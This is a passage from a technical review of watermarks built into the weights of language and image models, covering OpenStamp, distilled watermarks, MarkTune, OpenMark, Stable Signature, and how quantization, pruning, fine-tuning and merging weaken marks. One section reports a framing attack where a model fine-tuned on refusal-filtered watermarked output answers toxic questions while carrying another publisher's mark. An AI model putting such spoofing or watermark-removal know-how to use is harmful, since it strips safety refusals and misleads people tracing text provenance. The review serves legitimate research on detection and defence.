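Block and colleagues also tried adding noise to the network's last matrix, but the mark was either almost undetectable or too damaging. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits the same matrix with a planned pattern instead of noise.

This matrix, the unembedding layer $U$, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The rest of the network turns the text so far into a list of activations $h$, and the logits are $Uh$. Adding an offset $\Delta W$ to the matrix changes them to

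$$(U+\Delta W)h=Uh+\Delta W h.$$

The extra term depends on $h$, so the same offset, unlike a bias, can favor different tokens in different contexts.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "sugary", and a network with only two activations. The key determines the offset:

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\\1&0\\-4&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

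Suppose the activations after "The weather today was cold and" are $(1,0)$, so only the first column of each matrix matters. The key favors "grey" and "sugary".

| Token | Original logit | Offset | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 2 | 1 | 3 | 42.2 percent | 66.4 percent |
| overcast | 2 | 0 | 2 | 42.2 percent | 24.4 percent |
| windy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15.5 percent | 9.0 percent |
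| sugary | −4 | 1 | −3 | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent |

In another context the activations might be $(0,1)$. The second column then adds 1 to the logits of "overcast" and "windy", so the probability of "overcast" rises from 42 to 57 percent and that of "grey" falls from 42 to 21 percent. Activations of $(0.8,0.3)$ would mix the two patterns, adding 0.8 to the logits of "grey" and "sugary" and 0.3 to the others.

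A user who downloads the matrix $U+\Delta W$ sees only the sums. The first row, for example, is $(3,1)$, and the user can't tell from it that the 3 is an original 2 plus an added 1.

### How OpenStamp builds the offset

A real model has thousands of activations, and they don't sort contexts into neat groups. Bakshi and colleagues build the offset as a product of three matrices, $\Delta W=GSP$, which act on the activations from right to left.

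The first, $P$, rearranges the activations so that passages with similar meanings are close together, which is meant to make a paraphrase favor roughly the same tokens as the original. Bakshi and colleagues fit $P$ on 1.5 million samples of web text, using a separate model that measures similarity of meaning.

They then sort the rearranged activations into 254 clusters and fit $S$ to indicate which cluster a new context belongs to. The output of $S$ is approximate, so several clusters are usually active at once, as in the $(0.8,0.3)$ example. $G$ contains a green list for each cluster. A pseudorandom function with a secret seed selects a quarter of the vocabulary for each list, and those tokens get a bonus $\delta$, normally 1.

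Fitting $P$ and $S$ involves some training but leaves the network's other weights unchanged. The publisher computes the pseudorandom function in advance and stores the results in the matrix, so the network doesn't have to compute it. However, there are only 254 lists, far fewer than the one per vocabulary token in the simplest wrapper of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, so an outsider has less to work out.

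### Comparing two likelihoods

Bakshi and colleagues detect the mark by comparing the probabilities that the marked and original models give to a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{LLR}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

In the weather example, "grey" scores $\ln(0.664/0.422)$, or about 0.45, and "overcast" and "windy" each score −0.55. Text from the marked model averages about 0.12 per such choice, and text from the original model averages about −0.12. Over 200 such choices, the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart.

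This is nearly the same quantity that GaussMark's gradient approximates, but without the step that gives unmarked text a known distribution. A human writer who likes the word "grey" and uses it in 80 percent of these places would average about 0.25 per choice, more than the marked model does, without ever having used the model.

The ratio $p_{\text{marked}}(x)/p_{\text{original}}(x)$ averages 1 over texts from the original model, so it can reach 100 on at most 1 percent of them. But people and other models don't choose words with the original model's probabilities, so this bound doesn't limit false positives on their text. Bakshi and colleagues accept that their score has no universally valid false-positive rate, and they set the threshold by measuring scores on unmarked text.

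### Results on unmodified models

The main tests used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with 500 marked passages of 200 tokens for each setting. For unmarked text, Bakshi and colleagues took the passages that originally followed the prompts. The detector did not see the prompts.

OpenStamp detected at least 99.9 percent of watermarked news texts from Llama-2-7B at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The bias scheme of Christ and colleagues detected about 87 percent, and GaussMark and a network trained to imitate a green-list wrapper each detected between 45 and 55 percent. The texts had a similar perplexity across the methods, about 13.3.

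The results on other kinds of text use a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and one fixed strength for each method. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Scientific papers | Books | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.923 |
| Bias scheme of Christ and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.720 |
| GaussMark | 0.644 | 0.847 | 0.294 |
| Network trained to imitate a green list | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.133 |
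| Green-list wrapper, counting green tokens | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.491 |
| Green-list wrapper, comparing likelihoods | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.915 |

Every method does worst on code because code has low entropy. A better detector, which compares likelihoods, nearly doubles the wrapper's true-positive rate on code (last two rows).

The false-positive rates are less certain than their three decimal places imply. With 500 unmarked passages, 0.1 percent is half a passage, so the threshold is effectively the highest unmarked score. Even if none of 500 passages exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 percent.

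Much of OpenStamp's lead also comes from its detector. When Bakshi and colleagues used the likelihood comparison to rescore news text from the other methods, GaussMark's true-positive rate rose from 0.74 to 0.92 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.35 to 0.57 on Mistral-7B. The bias scheme's rate rose to 1.000 on both models. When they tested OpenStamp by counting green tokens, its true-positive rate fell to 0.86 at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and to 0.51 at 0.1 percent.

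The watermarked model's accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks was statistically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's, but these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the right answer, not how well it writes. On four further models, where detection was perfect at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the perplexity of the generated text rose by 15 percent for Olmo-3-7B, 16 percent for phi-4, 21 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 48 percent for the small SmolLM2-1.7B. Bakshi and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minimal, which seems to fit the benchmark results but to understate the rise in perplexity.

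*EditMark* (2025) presents another edit that needs no training. It claims no loss of performance but concedes that the edit slightly affects what the model already knew.

### What the edits reveal and what the detectors need

| | Bias scheme | GaussMark | OpenStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the released weights | Yes, if the model would normally have no output biases | No published test finds it | No published test finds it |
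| Needed to test a text | The key | The key, the original model and a gradient calculation | The model with both versions of its output layer |
| False-positive rate | Known, averaged over keys | Exact, averaged over keys | Measured on sample texts |

Neither GaussMark nor OpenStamp has a proof that its edit is hidden. Gloaguen and colleagues note that weight-editing methods offer no guarantee of undetectability, even where nobody has demonstrated an attack. An inspector might notice that one matrix is noisier than its counterparts in neighbouring layers. Bakshi and colleagues tested whether an outsider who knew the number of clusters could recreate them with different web text or a different random start. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. The imperfect match makes reconstruction harder, but agreement was still well above chance. The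 test didn't try to extract the lists from the released matrix.

As with the bias scheme, anyone who has the original weights can expose either edit by subtracting them from the marked weights, or can run the original model instead. Bakshi and colleagues say their method is therefore unsuitable for models whose original weights are already public. They have released marked versions of four popular open models, but these can serve only as demonstrations, since anyone can still download the unmarked ones.

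The detector needs the secret original weights, so only the publisher, or someone it trusts, can run it. A university would have to send its students' essays to the publisher and rely on the publisher's threshold.

Decoy keys could probably give OpenStamp's threshold a firmer statistical basis. The publisher would draw 999 other seeds, work out the offset each would have produced, and score the essay with all 1,000 keys. If the essay has no connection to the real key, that key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first once in 1,000 times on average. Frequent use of "grey" wouldn't matter, because it would raise many decoys' scores too. The activations don't depend on the seed, so the publisher would only need to recalculate the last layer. Bakshi and colleagues leave tests with statistical guarantees to future work, and it is still unknown how many marked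 texts such a test would catch.

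## Experiments that train a network to carry the signal

OpenStamp stores its green lists in one matrix and leaves the other weights unchanged. A publisher can instead train the whole network to write as though an existing wrapper were running. Gu, Li and colleagues tested this on three families of wrapper in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). They used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher was a model with a wrapper attached, and the student usually started as a copy of the same model without the wrapper.

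### Two ways to imitate a wrapper

A publisher who has the teacher's logits can train the student to copy its probabilities. Let $q_t$ be the teacher's distribution for token $t$ after the wrapper has changed it, and let $p_\theta$ be the student's. Training minimises the average divergence between them over a set of texts $D$:

$$L_{\text{logit}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_t D_{KL}\bigl(q_t\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

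In the weather example, the green list shifts the teacher's odds from even to 88–12, and training moves the student's odds towards the same split. The training texts don't need a watermark, because the student is trained to match the teacher's odds at each position, not to predict the word that came next. Gu and colleagues trained on ordinary web pages.

The other method needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes many marked passages, and the student trains on them in the usual way, by making each token more likely:

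$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

A single passage shows that the teacher wrote "grey" this time, but not how likely that choice was, so the student needs many passages to learn the probabilities. However, the two networks can have different vocabularies, and the person training the student doesn't need the key or the teacher's weights.

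When Llama-2-7B was both teacher and student, each method used about 164 million tokens of training text. A run took four to six hours on four data-center processors, excluding the time the teacher took to generate 640,000 watermarked passages for the second method.

### Which wrappers the student learned

Gu and colleagues generated 5,000 news-style passages of 200 tokens from each student with an ordinary sampler, then ran the wrapper's detector on them. The table gives the median p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high as the passage. A median of 0.01 means that a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate catches half the passages. The green lists contained a quarter of the vocabulary, and the wrapper added 2 to the logits of the tokens on them.

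| Wrapper | Preceding tokens used | With the wrapper | Student trained on logits | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0 | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ |
| Green list | 1 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| Green list | 2 | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson's rule | 2 | $10^{-75}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
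| Aaronson's rule | 3 | $5\times10^{-73}$ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson's rule | 4 | $4\times10^{-72}$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| No watermark | – | 0.5 | – | – |

The students reproduced a fixed green list about as well as the wrapper did. They also learned lists that depend on the preceding token, well enough for reliable detection, but mostly failed when the list depended on the two preceding tokens.

The students learned only a weak version of Aaronson's rule, and not all of them copied its tendency to produce repetitive text. When the rule used the two preceding tokens, 34 percent of the three-token sequences in the wrapper's text were repeats, compared with 3 percent in unmarked text. The figure was 11 percent for the student trained on logits and 34 percent for the student trained on text. Gu and colleagues suggest that the student trained on text learned to repeat from the teacher's repetitive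 passages, while the training text for the logit student was human prose.

The scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which reads its random numbers from a stored list, was easy to learn when every passage started at the same place in the list. With 256 possible starting places, the student trained on logits had a median p-value of 0.08, while the student trained on text reached 0.0001, the lowest value the test could give. Human training text contains no clue to the starting place, but a marked passage follows one stretch of the list throughout.

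Quality suffered mainly because the watermarks were strong. Unmarked passages had a perplexity of 11.8, compared with 16.5 for the green-list wrapper with one preceding token and 17.6 and 19.2 for the two students. Halving the bonus to 1 lowered the students' perplexity to 13.1 and 14.9 but weakened detection, raising their median p-values to 0.007 and 0.02. Quality fell much further when a small model, Pythia-1.4B, trained on text from Llama-2-7B. Its perplexity rose from 26.4 before training to 56 afterwards, compared with 34.7 when the same model ran with the wrapper.

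A trained student keeps its watermark with any ordinary sampler. Lowering the temperature strengthens the watermark, because it exaggerates differences in probability, so the student picks the favored tokens more often. When the student with one-token green lists always chose its most likely token, the median p-value fell from $7\times10^{-9}$ to $10^{-12}$.

Other groups have since distilled green lists with very different results. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, Zhao and Wu detected the distilled watermark in 58 percent of news passages from Llama-2-7B, and Xue and colleagues detected it in 83 percent from Llama-3-8B. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) detected it in 98.7 percent of English passages from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 95.8 percent of its answers to maths problems. They used a bonus of 2.3, trained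 on a mixture of English, German, mathematics and code, and had the student imitate only the teacher's highest-scoring tokens, which did less harm to the student's abilities. Differences in watermark strength probably explain much of the spread, so any claim that a new method beats distillation depends heavily on how strong the distilled watermark was.

### Why longer contexts are harder

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token occurs about 5,000 times on average in 164 million tokens of training text. There are about a billion possible pairs of preceding tokens, so the average pair occurs less than once. A student can memorise the lists for common pairs such as "of the", but it has no examples to learn the rest from.

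The student could have learned a shortcut, because the wrapper added up the ID numbers of the preceding tokens and hashed the sum. Two ID numbers below 32,000 have only about 64,000 possible sums, so a student that learned to add them would have had about twice as many lists to learn as with one token. The weak results suggest that the student didn't learn the addition.

Training on more data for five times as long reduced the median p-value for two-token green lists from 0.1 to 0.012. A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would still miss slightly more than half the passages. Gu and colleagues conclude that such watermarks are learnable but need more training. That may be true of a wrapper with such a simple shortcut, but a cryptographically strong wrapper wouldn't have one. By Kaneko's argument, a student could at best memorise the strong wrapper's lists for common phrases.

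A watermark that a student model can learn from marked text alone is harder to keep secret, because an outsider who collects enough marked text can teach it to another model.

### Learning a watermark without the key

Gu and colleagues showed how an outsider could exploit this. They collected 52,000 responses from Llama-2-Chat-7B with a green-list wrapper, discarded the refusals, and used the rest to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a model that seldom refuses. On 200 toxic questions, Llama never gave a harmful answer, while the fine-tuned Alpaca gave one 71 percent of the time. Alpaca's harmful answers had a median length of 593 tokens and a median p-value of 0.002 on the watermark test. Llama's publisher would therefore have detected its own watermark in many answers that Llama would have refused to write.

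This is an easy way to carry out the framing attack that worried Aaronson and Filan. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark should be used as evidence that a machine wrote a text, but not that a particular model did. Rotating between keys makes the attack harder. When half the training passages used one key and half another, the median p-value for a one-token green list rose from $8\times10^{-7}$ to between 0.01 and 0.03. The detector then has to try every key, which makes false alarms more likely unless the publisher raises the threshold.

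A model can also pick up a watermark unintentionally. Companies often train new models partly on text from existing ones, and some of that text may be watermarked. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, studied the traces this leaves. They had Llama-2-Chat-7B write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green list that depended on two preceding tokens. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples.

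The ordinary detector found little in the fine-tuned model's output, so Sander and colleagues designed a more sensitive test for people who have the model's weights. They feed marked text into the suspect model and check, at each position, whether its prediction for the next token is green. The marked text contains the word sequences after which a trace is most likely to appear. When only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was marked, the test gave a p-value below $10^{-5}$ after scoring 225,000 tokens, even though none of the test passages were in the training data. If the tester could see only the model's answers, at least 10 percent of the data had to be marked, and the test took about 10,000 queries.

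The test must ignore any word sequence that already occurs in the marked text the model is reading, because a model can copy such a sequence from its prompt without having trained on marked text. Before Sander and colleagues added this rule, the test that uses written answers gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for a model with no such training. With the rule, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

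The trace weakened quickly as the wrapper used more preceding tokens. Sander and colleagues trained on text that was entirely marked and scored 30,000 tokens of the resulting model's output. For a green list, the typical p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with one preceding token, $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four. Aaronson's rule showed the same pattern. Longer sequences recur less often in the training data, so the model memorises them less well, and fewer of the sequences in new text appeared in that data.

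The model memorises particular phrases. The lists for different sequences are unrelated, so a phrase that never appeared in the marked training text carries no trace of the watermark. A model that had learned the rule would also apply it to new phrases.

Such a trace can show that a company trained on another company's output, but it is too weak to identify the author of an essay. A p-value of $10^{-10}$ over 30,000 tokens is about 6.4 standard deviations above chance. The signal grows with the square root of the length, so a 200-token passage would average about half a standard deviation above chance. A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would catch roughly 4 percent of such passages. Anyone who wants to mark individual passages has to deliberately train the model to carry the signal.

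### Training for a higher detector score

Distillation makes the student follow a rule at every token, although the publisher cares only about the score of the finished text. Zhao and Wu's method, MarkTune, trains for that score directly. It starts with a GaussMark model, to which the publisher has added a small amount of secret noise. In each round, the model writes passages, GaussMark's detector scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring passages more likely.

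This is reinforcement learning, the same kind of training that developers use to improve a model's answers to maths problems, with the detector's score as the reward. The specific algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several passages for each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. If $\psi(y)$ is the score of a passage $y$, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\psi(y)\bigr]-\lambda L_{\text{quality}}(\theta).$$

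Without the second term, the model could raise its score by writing nonsense. Developers normally prevent this by penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities. Zhao and Wu argue that this penalty is a poor choice for a watermark, because the model must move away from those probabilities to become detectable. Their penalty instead measures either how poorly the model predicts human text or how far it is from a stronger model in the same family. With the usual penalty, MarkTune did no better than GaussMark at the same quality.

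Zhao and Wu explain the advantage partly by the fact that quality peaks at the best possible weights. A small step of size $s$ away from them reduces quality only in proportion to $s^2$, while the detector's score can rise in proportion to $s$. A step one tenth as large would keep a tenth of the signal but do only a hundredth of the damage. In a simplified model whose logits are linear in its weights, training with the stronger model as reference amounts to adding GaussMark's noise to the best weights instead of the original ones. The best weights of a real network aren't known, so this argument explains why the method might work but can't be used to predict how well.

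GaussMark's false-positive guarantee still holds, because the detector keeps using a stored copy of the original weights.

The table shows results on 200-token passages at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Each cell gives the true-positive rate followed by the perplexity. The detector had no access to the prompts.

| Model and task | Unmarked perplexity | GaussMark | MarkTune | SynthID wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
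| Qwen3-4B, news | 4.92 | 0.788, 5.16 | 0.964, 5.04 | 0.986, 5.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, long answers | 2.67 | 0.734, 2.83 | 0.942, 2.78 | 0.946, 2.76 |
| Llama-2-7B, news | 6.55 | 0.712, 6.78 | 0.982, 6.75 | 0.994, 6.73 |
| Llama-2-7B, long answers | 7.86 | 0.622, 8.13 | 0.930, 8.19 | 0.988, 8.06 |

MarkTune detects far more passages than GaussMark at about the same perplexity, and its detection rate is within about 2 percentage points of the wrapper's in three of the four cases. A distilled green list caught between 54 and 76 percent of passages, and its perplexity was higher than MarkTune's in every case. Zhao and Wu also tested general knowledge, maths and programming. Knowledge scores barely changed with any in-weights method, and MarkTune ranked first or second of three in both maths and programming.

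The perplexity comparison may make MarkTune look slightly better than it is. The human text in its training came from web pages, and more training on such text could lower perplexity on news stories even without a watermark. The detection results are more convincing, since the training data differed from the test prompts and the false-positive rate is supported by a proof.

### Training the watermark and the network together

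Some watermark rules are hard for a network to learn. When Xue and colleagues distilled a weak green list into Llama-3-8B, the student used green tokens noticeably less often than the teacher, but the detector still tested for the original lists. A green list that depended on more context was almost impossible to detect after distillation. Their method, OpenMark, therefore adapts the rule to what the student manages to learn.

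OpenMark replaces the hash function with a small neural network $M$. A frozen language-embedding model first turns the last ten words into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. From these numbers, $M$ calculates a bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary. The teacher is the original model with these values, multiplied by a strength $\delta$, added to its logits:

$$\ell_i'=\ell_i+\delta\,M_i(\text{last ten words}).$$

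The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities, as in ordinary distillation, while $M$ trains to make the teacher easier to match. Without other constraints, $M$ would shrink to zero, because the teacher is easiest to match when it has no watermark. Extra loss terms keep $M$'s values away from zero, balance the bonuses and penalties across the vocabulary, and stop it from always favoring the same tokens.

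After training, the publisher releases the student and keeps $M$. To test a text, the detector averages the values $M$ gives to its tokens. As with OpenStamp, the threshold is based on measured scores, and Xue and colleagues set it so that 1 percent of one collection of human web texts exceeded it. The detector then flagged 1.06 percent of other human web texts, 1.28 percent of the unmarked model's output and 0.82 percent of text from a different model.

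The other part of the training tries to make the watermark hard to erase. Xue and colleagues noticed that training on ordinary text weakens the mark mainly through the tokens that the watermark disfavors. They therefore build a reversed teacher, which favors those tokens, and let $L_{\text{anti}}$ measure how poorly the student imitates it. The gradient $g$ of $L_{\text{anti}}$ shows which small change to the weights would erase the mark fastest. The student then minimises

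$$L_{\text{sim}}(\theta)+\beta\left[L_{\text{anti}}(\theta)-L_{\text{anti}}\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)\right],$$

where $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the distillation loss. The bracket measures how much closer to the reversed teacher the student would get by taking a step of size $\alpha$ in the worst direction. For small steps it is about $\alpha\lVert g\rVert$, so training favors weights at which even the most harmful small change does little.

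Before any modification, OpenMark detected 92 percent of 200-token passages from Llama-3-8B at a 1 percent false-positive rate, with a perplexity of 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model. The distilled green list detected 83 percent at a perplexity of 4.9. When Xue and colleagues replaced $M$ with a neural network that didn't adapt, detection fell to 86 percent and perplexity rose to 4.6, so joint training accounts for more than half of OpenMark's advantage. On four reasoning tests, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

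Xue and colleagues also marked three models separately and ran each detector on all three models' text. Each detector flagged 91 to 92 percent of its own model's passages and no more than 1.3 percent of the others'. This suggests that several publishers could use the method without often mistaking one another's text for their own, although the experiment didn't test deliberate imitation of a mark.

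However, the adaptable rule is not a cryptographic function. It depends on the meaning of ten words in a way that a network can easily learn, and nobody has shown that an outsider with the released weights couldn't learn it too.

### Agents, images and physics models

OpenMarkX is the software platform around OpenMark. It supports 16 ways of marking text, most of them distilled wrappers, and lets a publisher compare detection, quality and resistance to changes. Xue and colleagues also used it to test four other kinds of output.

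| Output | How it is marked | True-positive rate at 1 percent | Relative loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers about images | OpenMark with a fixed $M$ | 0.86 | None measured |
| Final answers of an AI agent | OpenMark with a fixed $M$ | 0.82 | 8.4 percent in accuracy |
| Generated images | WMAR, which marks the tokens that make up an image | 0.90 | 4.6 percent in image quality |
| Predicted physical fields around an aircraft | A secret ripple added to the field | 1.00 | 0.6 percent in accuracy |

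The agent was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking things up. Its loss of accuracy is by far the largest in the table. An agent makes many choices before it answers, and a slightly worse word choice at one step could cause errors later, though Xue and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The detector examines only the final answer, so it can't show which actions the agent took. The physics detector needs a reference prediction for comparison, and its perfect score is weak evidence about text, since a field of numbers can easily hold a faint ripple.

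### A message in every picture

In-weights watermarks have a longer history in images. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, originally came with a wrapper that marked each finished picture, but a user could disable the wrapper by turning off one line of code. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) built the watermark into the network's weights instead.

A generator of this kind first produces a compressed description of a picture, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the description into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tune only the decoder. Beforehand, they train an extractor, a network that reads a 48-bit message from an image, and make it withstand changes such as cropping and compression. They then fix a message $m$ and train the decoder to minimise

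$$L=L_m+\lambda L_i.$$

Here $L_m$ measures how far the extracted message is from $m$, and $L_i$ measures the visible difference from the original decoder's image. Training takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images.

The decoder has a much easier task than a language model imitating a wrapper, because it adds the same message to every picture and doesn't need to compute a keyed function of the context. The user's random numbers affect only the compressed description, so changing the sampler doesn't remove the mark. The user could still remove it by replacing the decoder, if a compatible unmarked one is public.

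An unmarked picture should have a one-in-two chance of matching each bit of the message, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching at least 44 of the 48 bits. At that false-positive rate, the method detected 99 percent of unaltered pictures and 84 percent of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area. The usual measure of overall image quality hardly changed. A publisher can also give each customer a decoder with a different message. With 100,000 customers, Fernandez and colleagues estimated that they could trace 98 percent of unaltered pictures to the right customer.

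The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* calls Stable Signature the most representative method of building a mark into the generator by fine-tuning. Some successors take the customer's message as an input, so the publisher doesn't have to fine-tune a new decoder for each customer. Later work, including *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), found that people with access to the generator can remove the mark.

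### Larger models

The language models these researchers trained to carry a watermark had 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions, and there are reasons to expect either better or worse results at that size.

A larger network could store more lists and might therefore learn rules that depend on longer contexts. In the only direct comparison here, Sander and colleagues found nearly the same accidental trace in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but those sizes are too close to support a prediction about a model 50 times larger.

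Entropy could have the opposite effect if better models are more certain of their answers. Most of the tests used news stories, so a publisher whose model mainly writes code or solves maths problems should expect lower detection rates, or a greater loss of quality for the same detection rate.

The compute needed for distillation is unlikely to be the obstacle. Gu and colleagues needed about 24 processor-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. If compute grows in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger would need about 2,400 processor-hours, which is tiny compared with the compute needed to train such a model. MarkTune would need more, because the model has to write new passages throughout training and every score requires a gradient from the original network.

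MarkTune's measure of quality is also a problem. The publisher of a family's strongest model has no stronger one to use as a reference. Human text could serve instead, but training a carefully tuned assistant to predict web pages might make it a worse assistant. Perplexity, the main measure of quality in these experiments, might miss this, and so might multiple-choice tests. The agent's 8.4 percent loss suggests that publishers of large models should test them on long, multi-step tasks before trusting results from short passages.

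## Experiments on what the signal survives after release

Many people who download an open-weight model change it before using it. Gloaguen and colleagues point to almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Most of these people have no interest in the watermark, but their changes can still damage it.

When a user's changes to the model damage the watermark, the true-positive rate of the publisher's detector falls. Its false-positive rate on human writing stays the same, because the detector uses the key and, for some methods, stored copies of the model, but never the user's modified copy.

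### How ordinary changes weaken a mark

Quantization stores each weight at lower precision to save memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding can erase a small offset in a single weight, but it largely preserves the average over many weights. If the storable values are 0.01 apart and a watermark adds 0.002 to each weight in a large group, about four in five weights round to the same value as before and one in five rounds to the next value up, so the group's average still rises by about 0.002. The rounding errors add some noise, which makes the signal slightly harder to detect.

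Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, which erases any part of the watermark stored in them. However, the usual methods pick weights whose removal changes the network's output as little as possible. The watermark is part of that output, so these methods tend to preserve it.

Fine-tuning is more dangerous because it corrects the model's predictions. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ in some context, and the new training text uses that token a share $f_i$ of the time, the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the token's logit $z_i$ averages

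$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-f_i .$$

Suppose a watermark has raised the probability of "grey" from 50 to 88 percent, but people choose "grey" in only half of such places. The gap of 38 percentage points is a prediction error, so training on unmarked text lowers the logit for "grey" until the gap closes.

The speed of the correction depends partly on which weights can change. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very popular alternative that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices, which limits the corrections it can make.

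### The arithmetic of merging

Users merge the weights of two or more models, without further training, to combine skills such as German and mathematics or to restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. According to Scharff and colleagues, Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models.

Suppose the original weights are $\theta_0$ and the publisher releases $\theta_0+\Delta$. If a user averages the two models and gives the marked one a share $\alpha$, the result is

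$$\alpha(\theta_0+\Delta)+(1-\alpha)\theta_0=\theta_0+\alpha\Delta .$$

Averaging the marked and unmarked weights equally therefore halves the offset. A weight that was 2.0 before marking and 2.4 afterwards becomes 2.2. If the offset is in the output layer, its effect on the logits also halves. A green-list bonus of 2 shifts an even choice between a green token and another token to 88–12. After averaging, the bonus is 1 and the split is 73–27.

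If the average GaussMark score of marked passages drops from 4 to 2, the detection rate at a cut-off of 2.33 falls from about 95 percent to 37 percent. Restoring the original rate then takes about four times as much text.

Many users merge models with SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If the angle between them is $\Omega$, a halfway merge multiplies each set by $1/(2\cos(\Omega/2))$. This factor is almost exactly 0.5 when the two sets point in nearly the same direction and 0.71 when they are at right angles.

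Measurements of GaussMark fit the simple arithmetic quite well. Gloaguen and colleagues measured a true-positive rate of 0.99 at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Halving the average score should reduce the true-positive rate to about 0.63, and they measured 0.68 after a halfway SLERP merge. Scharff and colleagues started from a true-positive rate of 0.89 at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The same halving should reduce it to about 0.29, and they measured about 0.34.

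### The durability study

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of how well watermarks in open models withstand ordinary changes to the models. They marked copies of Llama-2-7B with distilled versions of a green list and of the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, with the bias scheme of Christ and colleagues, and with GaussMark. They then modified each copy and had it continue 100 news stories for 200 tokens each. They left out a watermark trained by reinforcement learning because they couldn't get good enough text from it.

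The table combines their results with later ones. Each entry in the last five columns is a true-positive rate. All the 8-bit results use the same quantization method, the pruning method is WANDA, and the merges are halfway SLERP merges with the unmarked model. The last row is for a training method designed to survive merging, explained later in this section.

| Watermark | Tested by | Model | Text length | False-positive rate | Unmodified | 8-bit | 20 percent pruned | Merged | Fully fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps |
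|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 200 tokens | 5 percent | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Distilled Kuditipudi scheme | Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 200 tokens | 5 percent | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bias scheme | Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 200 tokens | 5 percent | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.93 | 0.23 |
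| GaussMark | Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 200 tokens | 5 percent | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| OpenStamp | Bakshi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 200 tokens | 1 percent | 0.998 | 1.000 | – | – | – |
| MarkTune | Zhao, Wu and Block | Qwen3-4B | 200 tokens | 1 percent | 0.964 | 0.754 | 0.838 | 0.584 | – |
| GaussMark | Scharff and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not stated | 1 percent | 0.89 | – | – | 0.34 | – |
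| Distilled Aaronson's rule | Scharff and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not stated | 1 percent | 0.88 | – | – | 0.07 | – |
| Aaronson's rule, trained for merging | Scharff and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Not stated | 1 percent | 0.85 | – | – | 0.88 | – |

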